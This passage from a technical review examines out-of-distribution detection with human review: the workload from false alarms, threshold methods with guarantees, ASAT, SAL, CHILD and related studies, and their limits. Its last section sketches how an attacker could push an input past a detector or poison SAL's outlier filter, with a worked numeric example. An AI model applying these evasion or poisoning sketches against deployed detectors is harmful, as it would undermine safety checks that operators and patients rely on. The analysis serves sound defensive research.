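| FPR95 of zero | 100 | 100 | 495 | 83% | 6 |
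| FPR95 of 1.88% | 10 | 10 | 500 | 98% | 52 |
| FPR95 of 1.88% | 1,000 | 981 | 450 | 31% | 1.5 |

Lowering FPR95 from 1.88% to zero would save almost no work, because the threshold would still falsely flag 5% of known inputs. A better detector reduces the workload only if the operator also moves the threshold. Accepting 99% of known inputs would cut the false alarms to 99, but FPR95 does not measure how many more unknown inputs would then be accepted.

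Reviewers who see only the alarms also can't find the unknowns the detector missed. In the main example, the 9,407 accepted inputs include about two unknowns. Checking a random 20% of accepted inputs would add 1,881 reviews, three times the number of alarms, and would find 0.4 unknowns on average. Reviewers would then label about a quarter of all inputs, and after about 100,000 inputs they would have supplied as many labels as SAL's training set had.

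Active testing chooses which inputs an expert should verify, so that fewer labels can give an equally precise estimate of performance. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) points out that these labels come out of the same expert budget as training labels.

### Using the reviews to set the threshold

If people review flagged inputs anyway, their decisions can also help set the threshold. Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, use them to keep the missed-unknown rate below a chosen limit α, which is 5% in their experiments. Conformal thresholds, by contrast, limit false alarms. The method works with any detection score:

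1. Send every input to a person at first.
2. Estimate the missed-unknown rate at each possible threshold from the unknowns that people have identified.
3. Add a margin for sampling error, and choose the lowest threshold at which the total is at most α.
4. From then on, have people label every input at or below the threshold and a random 20% of those above it. Update the estimate and the threshold after each new input.

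Each unknown found in the random check counts five times in the estimate, because the check covers only a fifth of the accepted inputs. Suppose people find 380 unknowns among the flagged inputs and four in the check, all at the same threshold. The four represent about 20 missed unknowns, so the estimated missed-unknown rate is 20/(380 + 20), or 5%. Adding the margin brings the total above 5%, so the method must raise the threshold.

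Vishwakarma and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true rate stays at or below α at all times once people have identified a minimum number of unknowns. The proof assumes that inputs are independent draws from distributions that do not change, that extreme scores are rare, and that the labels are correct. Unlike the open-category method, theirs does not need the mixing proportion π, because people identify the unknowns directly.

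The main cost is the period before the system has a usable threshold, when people label everything. Vishwakarma and colleagues measured it with synthetic scores:

| Share of unknowns | Inputs labelled before the first usable threshold | Inputs received before the missed-unknown rate was within one point of the 5% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 14,167 | 93,011 |
| 5% | 7,054 | 53,971 |
| 10% | 3,549 | 50,748 |
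| 20% | 1,770 | 40,240 |

In every row, people had to find about 354 unknowns before the system could accept anything by itself. If 1% of inputs were unknown, finding that many would take about 35,000 labels. The last column matters because a threshold that misses fewer unknowns than the limit allows also flags more known inputs than necessary.

On the synthetic data, the best threshold misses exactly 5% of unknown inputs and accepts 89% of known ones. If 2.5% of inputs are unknown, people would still have to label about 30% of all inputs, 13% because the system flags them and 17% for the random check.

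These experiments used a smaller margin than the theorem requires, with constants chosen by simulation, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply to the version of the method they tested. They also set δ to 20%. With the theorem's margin and 1,000 possible thresholds, finding the first usable threshold would take about 17,000 unknown inputs, or about 700,000 inputs in total if 2.5% were unknown.

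### Updating the score as well

A better threshold can't fix a score that ranks unknowns badly, so *ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) also retrains the score. Each time people have found enough new unknowns, the system trains a small network on the original classifier's features to separate those unknowns from known training data, then recalculates the threshold for the new score.

With CIFAR-10 as the known data and 20% unknowns, ASAT kept the missed-unknown rate below 5%. When both methods started from the energy score, ASAT eventually improved the share of known inputs accepted by over 40% compared with changing only the threshold, but it was slower at the start because a changing score requires a wider margin.

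The guarantee again covers a different version from the one in the experiments. A network will probably make fewer errors on unknowns it has trained on than on new ones, so reusing their labels can make the estimated missed-unknown rate too low. The proven version avoids this bias by using only labels collected after the latest training. The version in the experiments reuses all earlier labels, which reduces the number of reviews needed. Yamada and colleagues also chose two settings by grid search.

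### Labelling a small part of the wild data

An operator can store wild data and label a small selection instead of reviewing a continuous stream. Bai, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Learning with Human Feedback*, compute SAL's gradient score for each wild input and send the k highest-scoring ones to annotators. Annotators assign each input to a known class or mark it "unknown". The classifier then trains on the newly labelled images of known classes, while the detector learns to separate the original labelled data from the confirmed unknowns.

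In their main experiments, half of the wild data were CIFAR-10 images with added noise, 40% were ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 10% were unknowns. These are the results with Textures as the unknown, with SCONE as a comparison that uses the wild data without labels:

| Wild inputs labelled | FPR95 | Accuracy on noisy known images |
|---|---|---|
| None (SCONE) | 37.15% | 85.56% |
| 100 | 22.16% | 86.62% |
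| 500 | 7.50% | 89.96% |
| 1,000 | 4.91% | 90.31% |
| 2,000 | 3.60% | 91.09% |

Most of the gain comes from having labels at all. When Bai and colleagues labelled 1,000 wild inputs chosen at random, FPR95 was 9.45%. Choosing the inputs by gradient score lowered it by only another 4.5 points, and choosing them by energy score raised it to 10.89%.

The annotators also corrected the filter's mistakes. Of the 100 inputs with the highest gradient scores, 43 were unknown and 57 were noisy images of known classes. An automatic filter would have treated all 100 as candidate outliers and trained the detector to reject noisy images of known classes. Because the annotators labelled them, those 57 images improved the classifier instead.

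These conditions are still favourable. The system started with half of the CIFAR-10 training set labelled, and the test unknowns came from the same source as those in the wild data. Labelling 1,000 examples would probably help less if unknowns were rarer or more varied.

### A fixed review budget for medical images

*CHILD* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) limits human review to 5% of a stream of medical images. The method estimates a dividing point between low and high detection scores and sends only images above it for review, since these may include unknowns that the detector would accept. It stores the features of reviewed images without retraining the network. It then raises a later image's score if the image resembles a confirmed known image more than a confirmed unknown one, and lowers the score if the reverse is true.

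Applied to OODD, a detector that already adapts to unlabelled test images, the reviews changed FPR95 as follows:

| Known data | Without reviews | With 5% reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| ISIC-4 (skin lesions) | 85.37% | 67.74% |
| Skin-40 (skin diseases) | 75.72% | 73.73% |
| NCT-CRC (bowel tissue) | 51.31% | 22.36% |
| BreakHis (breast tissue) | 78.13% | 77.24% |
| Average | 72.63% | 60.26% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from ISIC-4 and NCT-CRC. Even with reviews, the detector accepts 60% of unknowns on average, which is far too many for it to work unsupervised in a clinic. The rule for choosing images contributes little, since random selection with the same score corrections averaged 62.52% and did better than the rule on NCT-CRC.

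These tests used benchmark labels in place of physicians, so they do not measure how long reviews take or how often physicians disagree. None of the human-feedback papers by Vishwakarma, Yamada, Bai, Ye and their colleagues reports results from a live deployment.

Reviewing a false alarm can help prevent similar ones. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) tests this on inspection images of toothbrushes. The detector compares each image with a store of normal ones, and reviewers add normal images that it wrongly flagged. An average of 12.6 labels raised AUROC on new images to 97.2%, compared with 90.1% for the same number of randomly chosen labels. Adding every normal image in the pool gave 97.4% but required about 29 labels. The result covers only one product, but it suggests that labels are most useful on images the detector gets wrong.

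### When reviewers make mistakes

All these methods treat a reviewer's answer as correct. Yamada and colleagues consider this reasonable for experts but leave noisy labels to future work. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) instead models label accuracy as depending on people's effort, which can fall when they rely on help from an AI system.

The base-rate example shows why reviewer effort matters. When 83% of alarms are false, a reviewer who marks every alarm "known" is right 83% of the time but finds no unknowns. These errors also distort the estimated missed-unknown rate, because an unknown labelled "known" is left out of the calculation. The system can then appear to meet its 5% limit while missing well over 5% of unknowns.

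### What changes over time

Vishwakarma and colleagues note that the missed-unknown rate at a given threshold depends only on the unknown inputs. If a new camera makes known objects look unusual, the limit on missed unknowns can therefore still hold, but the number of false alarms will rise. In the base-rate example, if the detector accepted only 85% of known inputs instead of 95%, there would be 1,485 false alarms instead of 495.

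When new kinds of unknown appear, the rate may exceed the limit α because the estimate still relies on the old ones. SAL also did much worse on unknowns from a new source. Vishwakarma and colleagues suggest estimating the rate from only the most recent unknowns. If the estimate minus its margin exceeds α, the system treats the unknowns as having changed. It can then discard its old labels and send every input to people until it finds a new usable threshold.

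In their tests, a window of 5,000 unknowns detected a change sooner than one of 10,000, but was too small for the system to get close to the best threshold afterwards. Both windows are large for a system that rarely receives unknowns. If 1% of inputs are unknown, collecting 5,000 unknowns would take 500,000 inputs, and the unknowns could change again in the meantime.

Retraining the score can worsen the effect of a sudden change in the unknown inputs. Yamada and colleagues switched the unknowns from Places365 scenes to CIFAR-100 objects after 50,000 inputs. At first, ASAT exceeded the 5% limit by more than a method with a fixed score did, because ASAT's score had become specialised to the old unknowns. It then recovered and accepted more known inputs than the fixed score did. When the unknowns changed from near to far, there was no violation of the limit. None of these experiments changed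 the known data.

### Unknown classes hidden in the training labels

The labelled "known" data may contain a class that nobody has recognised. Zhang, Zhao and Zhou (2020), in *Exploratory Machine Learning with Unknown Unknowns*, give the example of community health centres that have no CT scanner. These centres diagnose asthma or pneumonia in patients who have a cough and shortness of breath, although some of them have lung cancer. A model trained on these records learns to misdiagnose lung cancer as asthma or pneumonia.

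Wild data would not reveal the problem because the cancer patients are in both the labelled and the wild data, so a method that detects differences between the two has no basis for picking them out. More labels don't help either if the reviewer sees the same records and makes the same diagnosis.

Low confidence is an ambiguous sign. A patient may be hard to classify because of an unrecognised disease, or because the records can't distinguish asthma from pneumonia in that case. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose collecting a new kind of measurement, such as a CT scan:

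1. Train a classifier that can decline to answer when its confidence is low.
2. If it declines too often, suspect a hidden class and list measurements that might reveal it.
3. Try each measurement on some of the training examples, and keep the one that allows the lowest combined cost of errors and refusals.
4. Retrain with that measurement, and apply the new model to the cases that the first one declined. A person then judges whether the remaining doubtful cases form a new class.

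The developer can make better use of the budget in step 3 by dropping the worse half of the candidate measurements after each round. With eight candidates and 240 tests, an equal split gives each candidate 30 tests. With three rounds of 80 tests, all eight candidates get 10 each, the best four get 20 more each, and the best two get another 40 each. The winner ends up with 70 tests instead of 30, which leaves more data for retraining.

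The method assumes that confident predictions are correct. If the first model confidently diagnoses a cancer patient with asthma, that patient never gets a scan. Zhang and colleagues argue that without this assumption, the problem would be intractable unless someone could supply the right labels from the incomplete records.

### Attackers and contaminated data

An attacker can alter an unknown input until the detector accepts it, or make one from scratch, like the "fooling" images in the OpenMax tests. Neither Vishwakarma and colleagues' guarantees nor ASAT's cover such attacks, because an attacker can change the distribution of unknowns at will.

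The random check gives some protection, since a person may recognise an altered image that the detector accepts. If an attacker sends ten such images and the detector accepts them all, a 20% check has an 89% chance of including at least one. CHILD selects only images just above its estimated boundary for review, so an attacker could avoid review by pushing an image's score far beyond it. Bai and colleagues' selection rule has a similar weakness, because a confident prediction produces a small gradient.

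A certificate of robustness is a proof that no change up to a certain size can get a particular input accepted. Suppose a score can provably rise by at most 2 for each unit of change in the input. If the threshold is 4.6 and an unknown scores 3.0, no change smaller than 0.8 units can get it accepted. The certificate doesn't cover larger changes, or unknowns that the detector already accepts. The guarantees for human feedback hold only on average over many inputs, so they don't provide such a proof for any single input. PQ learning allows an adversary to choose the test inputs, but only under strict assumptions.

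An attacker could also contaminate the wild data before training. SAL's filter uses the direction in which the squared projections of the gradients have the largest sum. Suppose 100 real unknowns have gradients of length 5 in one direction, giving a sum of 100 × 25 = 2,500. If an attacker added 30 inputs with gradients of length 10 in one direction at right angles to these, their sum would be 30 × 100 = 3,000. If we ignore the known inputs, the filter would use the attacker's direction and give every real unknown a score of zero. The SAL experiments in Du's thesis vary the mixing proportion, the datasets and the network, but do not include deliberate contamination.

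Contamination can also happen by accident. According to the toothbrush study, one mislabelled defect "poisons the bank" of normal images, because later defects that resemble it will then look normal. The study concludes that unlabelled images cannot safely be added after deployment, so a person has to check each one first. CHILD has a similar weakness, because if a physician wrongly confirms an unknown image as known, similar images that arrive later will get higher scores.
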